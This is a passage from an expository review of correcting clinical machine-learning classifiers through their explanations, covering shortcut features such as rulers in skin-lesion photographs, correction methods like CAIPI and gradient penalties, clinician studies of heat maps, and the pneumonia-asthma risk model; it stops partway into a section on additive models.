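# Correcting clinical classifiers through their explanations: requirements, evidence and risks

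## How a classifier is corrected through its explanations

A clinical classifier is a model that assigns a diagnosis, a finding or a risk level to a patient's image or record. Developers fit it to past cases with known answers, then check how often it is right on other cases from the same collection. That check can miss a model that relies on something other than signs of disease. Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. Doctors at the hospital that supplied the photographs placed a ruler beside lesions that worried them, so most malignant lesions in the collection have a ruler next to them and most benign ones do not. The model could give a new photograph a high cancer score mostly because of the ruler, and the score would still count as correct when a biopsy confirmed melanoma.

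The ruler is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. (Many papers call this a "confounder".) Real collections contain shortcuts too. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, used a public set of skin-lesion images in which coloured patches lie beside some of the lesions. Accuracy on photographs from the same hospital will not expose a shortcut, because the test photographs have the same rulers in the same places. External validation, which means testing on patients from sites or periods that supplied no training data, may show that something is wrong but will not identify the cause.

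An explanation is meant to show what a model's output depended on. A local explanation covers one patient. For images, it is usually a heat map, an overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output. A common way to compute one is Grad-CAM, which weights the patterns in a late layer of the network by how strongly the class score responds to them. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance as a short list of if-then rules. The usefulness of either kind is limited by its faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the model actually used. For example, an unfaithful heat map can fail to highlight a ruler in the image even when the ruler drives the score.

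Explanation-driven correction is any lasting change to a model made because a person objected to its explanation.

### Overrides, labels and reasons

Correcting a classifier through its explanations is different from overriding it. When a clinician rejects a single output, that patient gets a better decision, but the model does not change, so it gives the next lesion photographed beside a ruler the same inflated score.

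Correcting a label goes further, because the corrected case can be used in the next round of training. But in the opening example the classifier correctly labelled the lesion a melanoma, so there is nothing to override or relabel, and a clinician can object only to the reason. Relabelling helps a little with the opposite error, where the classifier calls a benign lesion malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph. Adding that case to the training data as benign provides evidence against relying on the ruler. However, the hospital produces few photographs of benign lesions with rulers, which is why the classifier learned the shortcut.

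*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes EluciDebug, an older, non-medical system that Kulesza and colleagues built to sort email. With label feedback alone, a user can mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal but can't control which words the sorter will use from then on. EluciDebug displayed the words and their weights and let the user raise or lower the weights directly. This was possible because the underlying model was simple enough to have one readable weight per word. In a neural network, nobody can find "the ruler weight" and lower it, so the correction has to be made through training.

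### The loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, named the general procedure explanatory interactive learning. In this training loop, the model shows its predictions with explanations, and a person corrects either or both. They built it on active learning, an established technique in which software picks unlabelled cases and asks an expert to label them. In active learning, the expert does not see the model's prediction or the reasons for it.

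1. The software selects a case, often one where the model is least certain.
2. The model predicts a label for it.
3. An explanation method computes which parts of the input the prediction depended on.
4. The person looks at the case, the prediction and the explanation, and sends back a correction if one is due.
5. The software adds the correction to the training material and refits the model.

The rounds repeat until the model is good enough or the expert's time runs out.

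The person's task in step 4 depends on what went wrong. If the prediction and explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting ask only for the right label. The new case is a correct prediction with a wrong explanation, where the person marks the parts that should not have affected the prediction. Teso and Kersting warn that explanations from the first rounds can be arbitrarily bad, because the model has learned almost nothing yet, and suggest showing them only after a warm-up.

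A small study suggests that explanations can help people notice when a classifier has learned the wrong rule. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a toy classifier of three-by-three-pixel images. When the students saw only its predictions, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule, compared with 12% when they also saw explanations that never converged to that rule. The images were tiny and the students all knew the correct rule, conditions that rarely hold for radiographs.

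### Counterexamples

The hard part of step 5 is turning a mark on a picture into a change in the model. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, does this by changing the training data. For each part that the person marked as irrelevant, the software makes several copies of the case, alters that part in each copy, and keeps the label. For example, a picture of a melanoma with a ruler produces more pictures in which the ruler is missing, blurred or replaced by noise, all labelled "malignant". Once these copies are in the training set, the ruler separates the classes less well, so the model has to fit the lesion.

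Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two copies of an image that differ only in whether a ruler is present, and the fitting procedure requires both to lie at exactly the same distance from the decision boundary. The ruler's presence then cannot change the score, so its weight must be zero. With real data, training on such copies pushes the weight towards zero but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero.

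Teso and Kersting list three ways to alter the marked part: randomise it, change it to another value, or borrow the value from other training cases of the same class. The last option looks like a mistake for a shortcut such as a ruler, because most other melanoma images in the collection also contain rulers, so borrowing from them would usually put the ruler back.

CAIPI needs no access to the model's internals and works with any explanation method. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which randomly alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. They tested the copying step on pictures of clothing to which they had added a small grey square, whose shade revealed the correct label in the training set but was random in the test set. A network trained without corrections scored 48% on the test set. With one altered copy per picture it scored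 82%, and with three copies about 85%. A program supplied these corrections, which were all correct and complete. Later researchers applied CAIPI to medical images.

### A penalty on the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already found a more direct route. They left the data alone and changed the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. An ordinary loss charges the model for wrong answers. Theirs also charges it for sensitivity to features that a person has ruled out:

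$$L(\theta,X,y,A)=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}(A_{nd}\,g_{nd})^{2}+\lambda_2\sum_{i}\theta_i^{2}$$

The indices $n$, $k$ and $d$ run over the $N$ training cases, the $K$ classes and the $D$ input features (pixels, for an image). $X$ is the table of inputs, and $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in case $n$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters and $\theta_i$ for one of them. The mask $A$ holds the person's correction, with $A_{nd}$ equal to 1 if she marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in case $n$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient $g_{nd}$ measures sensitivity as the rate at which the sum of the model's log probabilities for all classes in case $n$ changes with $x_{nd}$. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights of the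 second and third terms.

The first sum penalizes wrong answers, the second penalizes any effect that marked features still have on the model's output, and the third is a standard penalty on large parameters. A mask of zeros makes the second sum zero, and most cases can go without a mask.

Ross and colleagues penalize attention to irrelevant features rather than requiring attention to relevant ones. They point out that a good model may respond only weakly to a relevant feature when a case is clear-cut, and nobody knows in advance how strong the response should be. They also chose a penalty over an outright ban because people draw masks imprecisely.

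$\lambda_1$ is hard to set by the usual method, accuracy on held-back data, because those data also contain the shortcut and choosing by accuracy would favour a model that keeps it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two sums are roughly equal. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger value outweighed the labels and accuracy fell to chance. On handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner that gave away the label, their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on test images with random squares. With masks over the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same network's level on clean digits.

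### The ruler in numbers

Two features are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let a logistic model (one that adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability) score a lesion by its log-odds of being malignant:

log-odds = 1 × asymmetry + 2 × ruler present − 1.5

Asymmetry is scored from 0 to 2, the ruler is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the classifier predicts "malignant" when the total, the log-odds, is above zero. The gradient of the log-odds is 1 for asymmetry and 2 for the ruler. A dermatologist marks the ruler as irrelevant, so the mask is (0, 1). Multiplying the mask by the gradient entry by entry, then squaring and adding, gives (0 × 1)² + (1 × 2)² = 4, so the penalty is 4λ per patient. If training reduces the ruler's weight to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.25λ, and a ruler multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by about 1.6 instead of 7.4. The weight on asymmetry is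 not penalized, whatever its size.

The ruler's weight may not reach zero. Lowering it from 2 to 1.5 reduces the penalty by 1.75λ, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0 reduces the penalty by only 0.25λ. The ruler still helps the classifier get answers right in the training data, so training stops at the weight where a further decrease would raise the prediction loss as much as it lowers the penalty.

Using log-odds simplifies the arithmetic, but the formula of Ross and colleagues uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities. For a two-class model that gives a malignant probability $p$, this gradient is (1 − 2$p$) times the weight. The penalty for the ruler's weight of 2 is therefore 2.56λ at $p$ = 0.9 and zero at $p$ = 0.5, so it is larger for patients on whom the model is more confident.

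Suppose a faint melanoma at the training hospital has asymmetry 0 and is photographed with a ruler. The old model gives 0.5 and finds it. The corrected model, if the other two numbers stay the same, gives −1 and misses it. At a second hospital, staff photograph every lesion with a ruler, and a harmless mole there has the same two feature values. The old model raised a false alarm, and the corrected one gets it right. No model with only these two features can be right about both patients. The training hospital has more cases like the melanoma and the second hospital has more like the mole, so the correction lowers accuracy at the training hospital and raises it at the second. A drop in accuracy on the original data therefore doesn't prove that a correction failed. But the correction does lose useful information, because the ruler was a sign that doctors at the training hospital were suspicious,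 and without it the model misses a cancer that it used to catch.

### Sugar beet leaves

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues found the same pattern in measurements for *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), in which they trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly) and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the eye can see. The network reached 99% accuracy, which was suspiciously high for a difficult task. Heat maps showed that it was using the agar to classify infected samples, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

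A plant physiologist judged that the background is always a wrong reason, and the team used that judgement to make masks for all the images. They then retrained the network with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM displays, instead of the raw pixels. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the maps moved onto the leaf and its spots. The team had no samples free of the shortcut, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour. The original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87% when that colour was the average of the non-leaf regions. The scores were 50% and 82% when it was the average of the whole image.

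These results are encouraging but limited. Overwriting the background removes only the shortcut that was already known, and the leaves still came from the same greenhouse and camera, so the test falls well short of external validation. Later tests on chest X-rays have been more demanding of such penalties. The correction also partly failed. On ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, no setting made the network ignore the background entirely, probably because those images contain too little information about the leaf to replace what the background provided.

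### Clean maps and unchanged accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues ran the same tests on six correction methods. Their typology describes each method by how it carries out four steps (select, explain, obtain feedback, revise) and sorts the revisions into penalties for wrong regions, rewards for right regions, and additions to the dataset. On digits with the telltale square, the uncorrected network scored 79%, and both Ross and colleagues' penalty and CAIPI's counterexamples raised the score to about 99%. CAIPI needed considerably more masks than the penalty, which needed only a few dozen. CAIPI also performed worse when the masks covered only half of the square, because every altered copy still contained the other half.

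For the skin images, Friedrich and colleagues removed photographs with coloured patches from the test set, so a model that had stopped using patches had a chance to do better. This time, however, none of the six corrected models outperformed the uncorrected network. That network scored 88.4%, as did the one trained with a penalty on its Grad-CAM maps, even though the penalty changed the explanations considerably. The share of the patch area they marked fell from 35% to 1% when measured by Grad-CAM, and from 64% to 35% when measured by LIME, which was not used in training.

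Part of the improvement from such a penalty shows up only under the explanation method used to correct the model, though some carries over to other methods. A developer who checks a correction with the same heat map that produced it will therefore overrate the result. One of the corrected skin models marked the dark corners of the images, another possible shortcut that nobody had masked. More troubling, one of the six penalties, CDEP, gained about 18 percentage points on the digits from correct masks, and about as much from meaningless masks that touched neither the digit nor the square. That model's improvement therefore did not come from the content of the correction.

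Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons* (2021), objected that input gradients only approximate a model's decision boundary. They based their penalty instead on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, this method did best on the digits when the masks were correct, but its performance collapsed when they were meaningless. Teso and colleagues also survey a shift from pixel-level corrections to corrections of prototypes and concepts. Prototypes are image parts that a model has learned to use as evidence for a class. Concepts are named, meaningful attributes, such as joint-space narrowing in a joint radiograph, that a model estimates before producing its output.

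### When local explanations oversell a model

Everything so far depends on the expert seeing the right cases. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) noticed that the way cases are selected can prevent this. If the software selects the cases on which the model is least certain, the expert never sees its confident mistakes. The expert sees a run of sensible explanations instead and concludes that the model is sound. Popordanoska and colleagues called the gap between the performance these cases suggest and the true performance "narrative bias". Shortcuts are easy to miss this way, because a model that relies on a ruler in a photograph gives that photograph a confident score, and the software then doesn't select it for review.

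The proposed remedy, explanatory guided learning, has the person choose the cases instead of the software. The software summarises the whole model as a set of rules, usually 5 to 30, and the person looks for a bad rule and supplies a case that contradicts it. One rule from a model of hepatitis patients predicted death for anyone aged 39 to 48 with an alkaline phosphatase value above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule in seconds, and would immediately reject one that predicted malignancy whenever a ruler was present.

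In the experiments, a program simulated the supervisor. On artificial data with many small, scattered clusters of the rare class, the guided method reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.70. Selection by uncertainty reached 0.52 because it kept returning to clusters the model had already found. The evidence on overselling is limited. In 12 of the 15 ordinary datasets, selection by uncertainty made the model look worse than it was, as expected of a method that seeks out hard cases. Large positive bias appeared mainly where Popordanoska and colleagues had planted clusters of serious errors. The guided method's low bias follows largely from its design, because a supervisor who deliberately supplies the model's mistakes will not overestimate its performance.

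Global explanations require more attention from the expert, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using them at intervals within the ordinary loop. The rules also only summarize the underlying model, with an F1 score against it that usually stayed above 0.8, so they can omit a shortcut that the model uses. All the real datasets in these tests were tables with 4 to 30 named columns. Photographs have no such columns, so a rule cannot mention a ruler in the image unless someone first gives the model a feature for "ruler present".

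## What clinicians ask of explanations and what they notice in them

In most of the experiments described so far, a program supplied the corrections, and it was always given the shortcut's location in the input. In a hospital, a clinician has to read the explanation, recognise that the reason is wrong and bother to object. When researchers have asked clinicians what they want from explanations, the answers have been fairly consistent. Separate tests of whether people notice a wrong reason in an explanation have had discouraging results.

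### What clinicians say they want

In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed mock-up displays to 21 nurses and physicians who treat critically ill children in Pittsburgh. The displays explained a model that estimates a child's risk of dying in hospital from 146 features, such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each display listed the features that raised or lowered one patient's estimated risk, as computed by SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The participants met in three groups for about 90 minutes each, criticised five versions of the display and filled in a questionnaire. One of the researchers recruited them through professional contacts, so they may have been more interested in such tools than their colleagues.

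The participating clinicians wanted to check whether the model was credible, mainly by comparing its risk factors with their own medical knowledge. They also wanted to learn something about the patient. Physicians hoped for help deciding whom to see first, while nurses wanted information they could act on, such as an alert to a change or a reason to call a physician.

One of their examples shows that whether a reason is sound can depend on the patient. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, is normally a bad sign, but participants said that a high predicted risk based on a low score would worry them less if they knew the child was sedated. Unlike a ruler in a photograph, the coma score is medically relevant to the risk of death, though not in this child, so a penalty that suppressed it for everyone would make the model worse. It would be better to give the model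 information about sedation, and participants did suggest adding medications to the inputs, as well as normal ranges that depend on the child's age. It is encouraging that they offered these corrections, since they had generally not wanted explanations in order to improve the model.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two academic medical centres. Their model uses 55 features, many of them measured repeatedly, to predict whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They compared three types of explanation:

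- An attribution explanation scores how much each measurement contributed to the prediction.
- A counterfactual explanation shows which measurements would have to be different for the patient to leave the highest-risk group.
- A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction, such as a heart rate above 92 together with a respiratory rate above 20.

Each participant saw all three types of explanation for five synthetic patients and rated statements about them from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). On average, they agreed mildly that the explanations increased their trust in the predictions, with mean ratings of 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding. Most participants wanted shorter explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred to see only the few most important features,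 and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions to the full rule. Physicians rated explanations as more important after working with them, but nurses did not. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because nurses follow protocols that an explanation rarely changes.

The trust ratings warrant some caution because participants never saw a clearly wrong prediction. The model had flagged all five patients, and an expert clinician had confirmed that all five looked high-risk. The survey therefore can't show whether participants would have trusted the model less when it was clearly wrong.

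Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five features that best indicated the patient's risk, then let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Participants changed 0.68 features on average. Brown and colleagues see this as a benefit, similar to getting a second opinion, though they warn that explanations can lead to poorer decisions when the prediction is wrong. The result complicates correction, which relies on clinicians judging the model's reasons independently, because seeing those reasons slightly changed the clinicians' own judgement.

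For *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025), Storås, Dreyer and colleagues sent five experienced gastroenterologists, who already knew something about machine learning, a questionnaire about a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. The doctors judged Grad-CAM heat maps and concept-based explanations, including TCAV and concept relevance propagation (CRP). TCAV scores how strongly a concept, which the user defines with example pictures, affects the network's predictions for a class of images. CRP draws a separate heat map for each concept the network has learned.

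Four of the five doctors liked the idea of receiving explanations but disagreed about which kind. Several asked for the information to be as simple as possible. They found Grad-CAM easy to read, although it shows only where the important region is, not what the network detected there. One doctor wanted no explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists. Storås and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for clinical use but that developers could learn from them.

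### A list of requirements

These studies support six requirements for an explanation that clinicians will use:

1. It should make clinical sense. Barda and colleagues' participants distrusted counterintuitive risk factors, and one of Storås and colleagues' doctors valued TCAV as a check on whether the network used the right patterns.
2. It should come with the patient's context. Barda and colleagues' participants asked for raw values, trends, treatments and the baseline risk, since a predicted risk of 40% means more if the usual risk is 2%.
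3. It should help someone decide what to do. The support comes mainly from the nurses in Barda and colleagues' groups.
4. It should take little time to read. All three studies support this.
5. It should offer more detail on request and suit different roles. Barda and colleagues' participants asked for this directly. Brown and colleagues found that 18 of 39 wanted several types of explanation together, and the five gastroenterologists disagreed about what they preferred.
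6. It should come with evidence that the model predicts well. Barda and colleagues' participants wanted performance figures, and those who knew more about modelling also wanted comparisons with existing risk scores.

The three studies had 65 participants in total and mostly recorded opinions, so the list describes what clinicians would welcome. Some of these preferences make correction harder. Short displays save clinicians time, but they leave out most of what an investigator would want to see. Brown and colleagues' attribution displays, for example, showed five to seven of the model's 55 features, so a shortcut that ranked tenth would not have appeared.

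Faithfulness is missing from the list, probably because clinicians can judge whether an explanation agrees with medicine but cannot directly see whether it is faithful. Storás and colleagues found a case where an explanation agreed with medicine but missed what the network was doing. According to TCAV, surgical instruments had no significant effect on the network's decisions. This made medical sense, since instruments appear in both normal and abnormal images, and the doctors generally found that the TCAV scores matched their expectations. The CRP heat maps suggested instead that the network used instruments as evidence for "normal". When the researchers cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into others, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly. The network was using a shortcut that could hide disease, and TCAV had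 not detected it.

### The Jabbour trial

In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians stop relying on a prediction when they are shown a plainly wrong reason for it. According to The Hospitalist, they surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and randomly assigned 226 to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

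Each clinician assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. The cases included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians assessed the first two cases without help, as a baseline, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The model's explanations were heat maps.

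Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of this model's heat maps, which marks the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. The heat map showed the fault fairly accurately, because the researchers had trained the model to predict age, which is visible in bone density, and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia.

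Baseline accuracy was 73%. The changes from it, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the heat maps, clinicians recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions. If the heat maps had led them to disregard those predictions, accuracy should have returned to about 73%. Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement was 2.3 points (2.2 from the table's rounded figures) and not statistically significant, so the trial is consistent with a small benefit or none.

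Most of the harm came from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often accepted diagnoses that the patients did not have. The heat maps did little to prevent this. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the explanations were obviously faulty and had expected participants to notice.

One possible reason is that a heat map leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. When it highlights a collarbone, the clinician has to think of bone density, connect it with age, and realise that the model is using age in place of signs of pneumonia. Many participants may have had no reason to think of this. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, which puts the number of participants at 572, reports that 66.7% did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

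The trial is limited as evidence about correction because its primary outcome, diagnostic accuracy, doesn't separate clinicians who missed the fault from those who saw it and followed the prediction anyway. The second group could still have sent the developer a useful objection. The participants were also younger than average and were the people who make treatment decisions, so specialists with more experience of such displays might do better. Still, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, and the trial's participants are among the clinicians who would review it.

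### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The heat maps in the Jabbour trial at least showed the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether an explanation reveals a shortcut to a reader who doesn't know what to look for.

The researchers built models with known shortcuts. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the images of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate the stage of bone development. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the added feature, they inserted it into clean images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class associated with the feature, they counted the model as relying on it. They also kept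 sound models, for which fewer than 10% of predictions switched.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. When a model relied on the tag and the tag was in the image, the maps generally marked it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Someone who already suspects the tag can therefore confirm it with a heat map. But no heat-map method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

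Heat maps are much less helpful for images without a tag, because the model may still have learned the shortcut but the map has no tag to mark. The maps from sound and faulty models did differ somewhat on such images, but a hospital would not normally have a sound copy of its model for comparison, and the difference would not give anyone reason to suspect a tag. This adds to the case-selection problem that Popordanoska and colleagues raised, because an expert who reviews only untagged images has almost no chance of finding the fault.

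The heat maps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged X-rays to sound models, the maps often marked the tag. For hand X-rays, the similarity between these maps and the map expected from a faulty model was between 0.46 and 0.61. A clinician who saw such a map could reasonably object to a shortcut that the model was not using, and the developer might then try to fix a sound model.

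Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw heat maps from a method called SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or no explanation. The median ratings were:

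| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Among people without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to a neutral 3. But those who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, which looks more like general caution than detection of the fault. TCAV also requires someone to choose the concepts to test, so it can confirm that a model relies on stripes only if someone has thought to test for them.

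The participants were not selected as clinicians, and the study used dog breeds rather than pneumonia, so it provides little evidence of how often a radiologist would miss a hospital tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about the methods. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on their ability to reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may be effective. However, its score evaluates the explanation method, so a busy clinician might still misread the displays from a method that scored well.

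### Automation bias and the newer studies

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, can be very strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, which shows that experience gives only partial protection. The system was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in practice.

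Newer evidence is mixed on whether an explanation would have helped those radiologists. In one experiment covered by the 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In the staged study *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated gestational age, and adding explanations to the model's predictions did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their reported trust in it. Their confidence did rise, perhaps partly because they were doing the task for the third time.

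Other results are more favourable. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the model's output. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

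*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, offers a hint of how explanations might help. After a wrong prediction, participants' average confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and by 0.056 without one. After a correct prediction, it rose more with an explanation. Both differences are in the hoped-for direction, but the standard errors were large.

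Explanations evidently help some clinicians with some tasks, but their effect is less dependable than that of the model being right or wrong. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 scoping review, the two most consistent influences were whether the model was right and the clinician's existing attitude to AI.

Most of the favourable evidence also concerns overrides. A heat map that marks healthy tissue may help a radiologist reject one false alarm, but to correct the model she would also have to notice when it reaches a right answer for the wrong reason. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* likewise argues that explanations can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even if they cannot reliably reveal a shortcut. The newer studies therefore make a better case than the Jabbour trial did for showing clinicians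 explanations during patient care, but they give little reason to expect clinicians to discover shortcuts while using them.

### Diagnosis and audit

A defender of explanation-driven correction can reply that these experiments mostly test the wrong activity, because clinicians diagnosing a patient are not looking for faults in software. A dedicated audit would give them time, a large set of cases and an instruction to find what is wrong with the model.

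Some successes support this reply. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large collection of hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The article also describes how DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and found that they relied on shortcuts. Storås and colleagues found their instrument shortcut the same way, at a desk with no patient present, as did the team that noticed its network was using the agar around sugar beet leaves.

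But lack of time cannot fully explain the failures. The clinicians in the Jabbour trial were answering a web survey with no real patient waiting, though some may have hurried through it. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to decide whether a model was fit for use, which is close to an audit, rather than to make a diagnosis. Without a warning, the participants still did not clearly reject the faulty model.

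In the instrument case, Storås and colleagues started with a specific suspicion and could test it by changing the images and measuring the effect on the predictions. This seems to be what was missing elsewhere. The heat map only gave them the idea. A hospital could audit a classifier the same way. Before anyone looks at an explanation, staff would list possible shortcuts, such as film markers, tubes, the type of scanner and signs of age. They would then pick cases with and without each feature, compare the explanations, and add or remove the feature to see whether the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise that confirming a visible shortcut with a heat map requires images that contain the shortcut and a map computed for the class it predicts.

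In such an audit, the clinician mainly has to decide whether a feature is medically relevant to the diagnosis, and doesn't have to discover the shortcut herself. Adebayo and colleagues agree that this decision requires subject expertise. It is much closer to what clinicians already do well, as the Pittsburgh participants showed with the coma score. None of these studies gave the same clinicians both tasks, so how much better they would do in an audit is unknown.

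The form of a model's inputs also affects how easily clinicians can question its predictions. The priest's visit was easy to question because it was a named item in the patient's record and appeared near the top of a list of predictors. The biased pneumonia model took only pixels as input, so clinicians had to work out from a coloured patch over the bones that it was using age.

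## A pneumonia risk model edited by hand

When a model adds up the effects of named inputs, a developer can remove a misleading effect directly, without masks or retraining. The best-known example is from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, in which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than similar patients without it, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

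The pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the model was meant to help doctors decide whom to treat at home, and it would favour sending asthmatic patients home because earlier ones had done well in intensive care.

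### Where the pattern first turned up

The data came from a mid-1990s project, led from the University of Pittsburgh, that aimed to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes 14,199 adult patients discharged from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 variables covering history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died.

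Cooper and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, whether 10% of the patients were picked or 60%.

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, report that the project's clinicians would accept a death rate of about 1% among patients the model classified as low-risk. At a setting that met this limit, the rules classified 1,521 of the test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died.

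Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues recount that the rule learner produced the rule "asthma implies lower risk" on one of the project's datasets. The team assumed that their neural network had learned the same thing. They could have tried to fix this, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma variable, but they had no way to find out what else in it needed repair. It might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients, although the network was more accurate. The logistic model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

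### A model made of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with generalised additive models (GAMs). Such a model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. Their version also includes a few terms for pairs of features:

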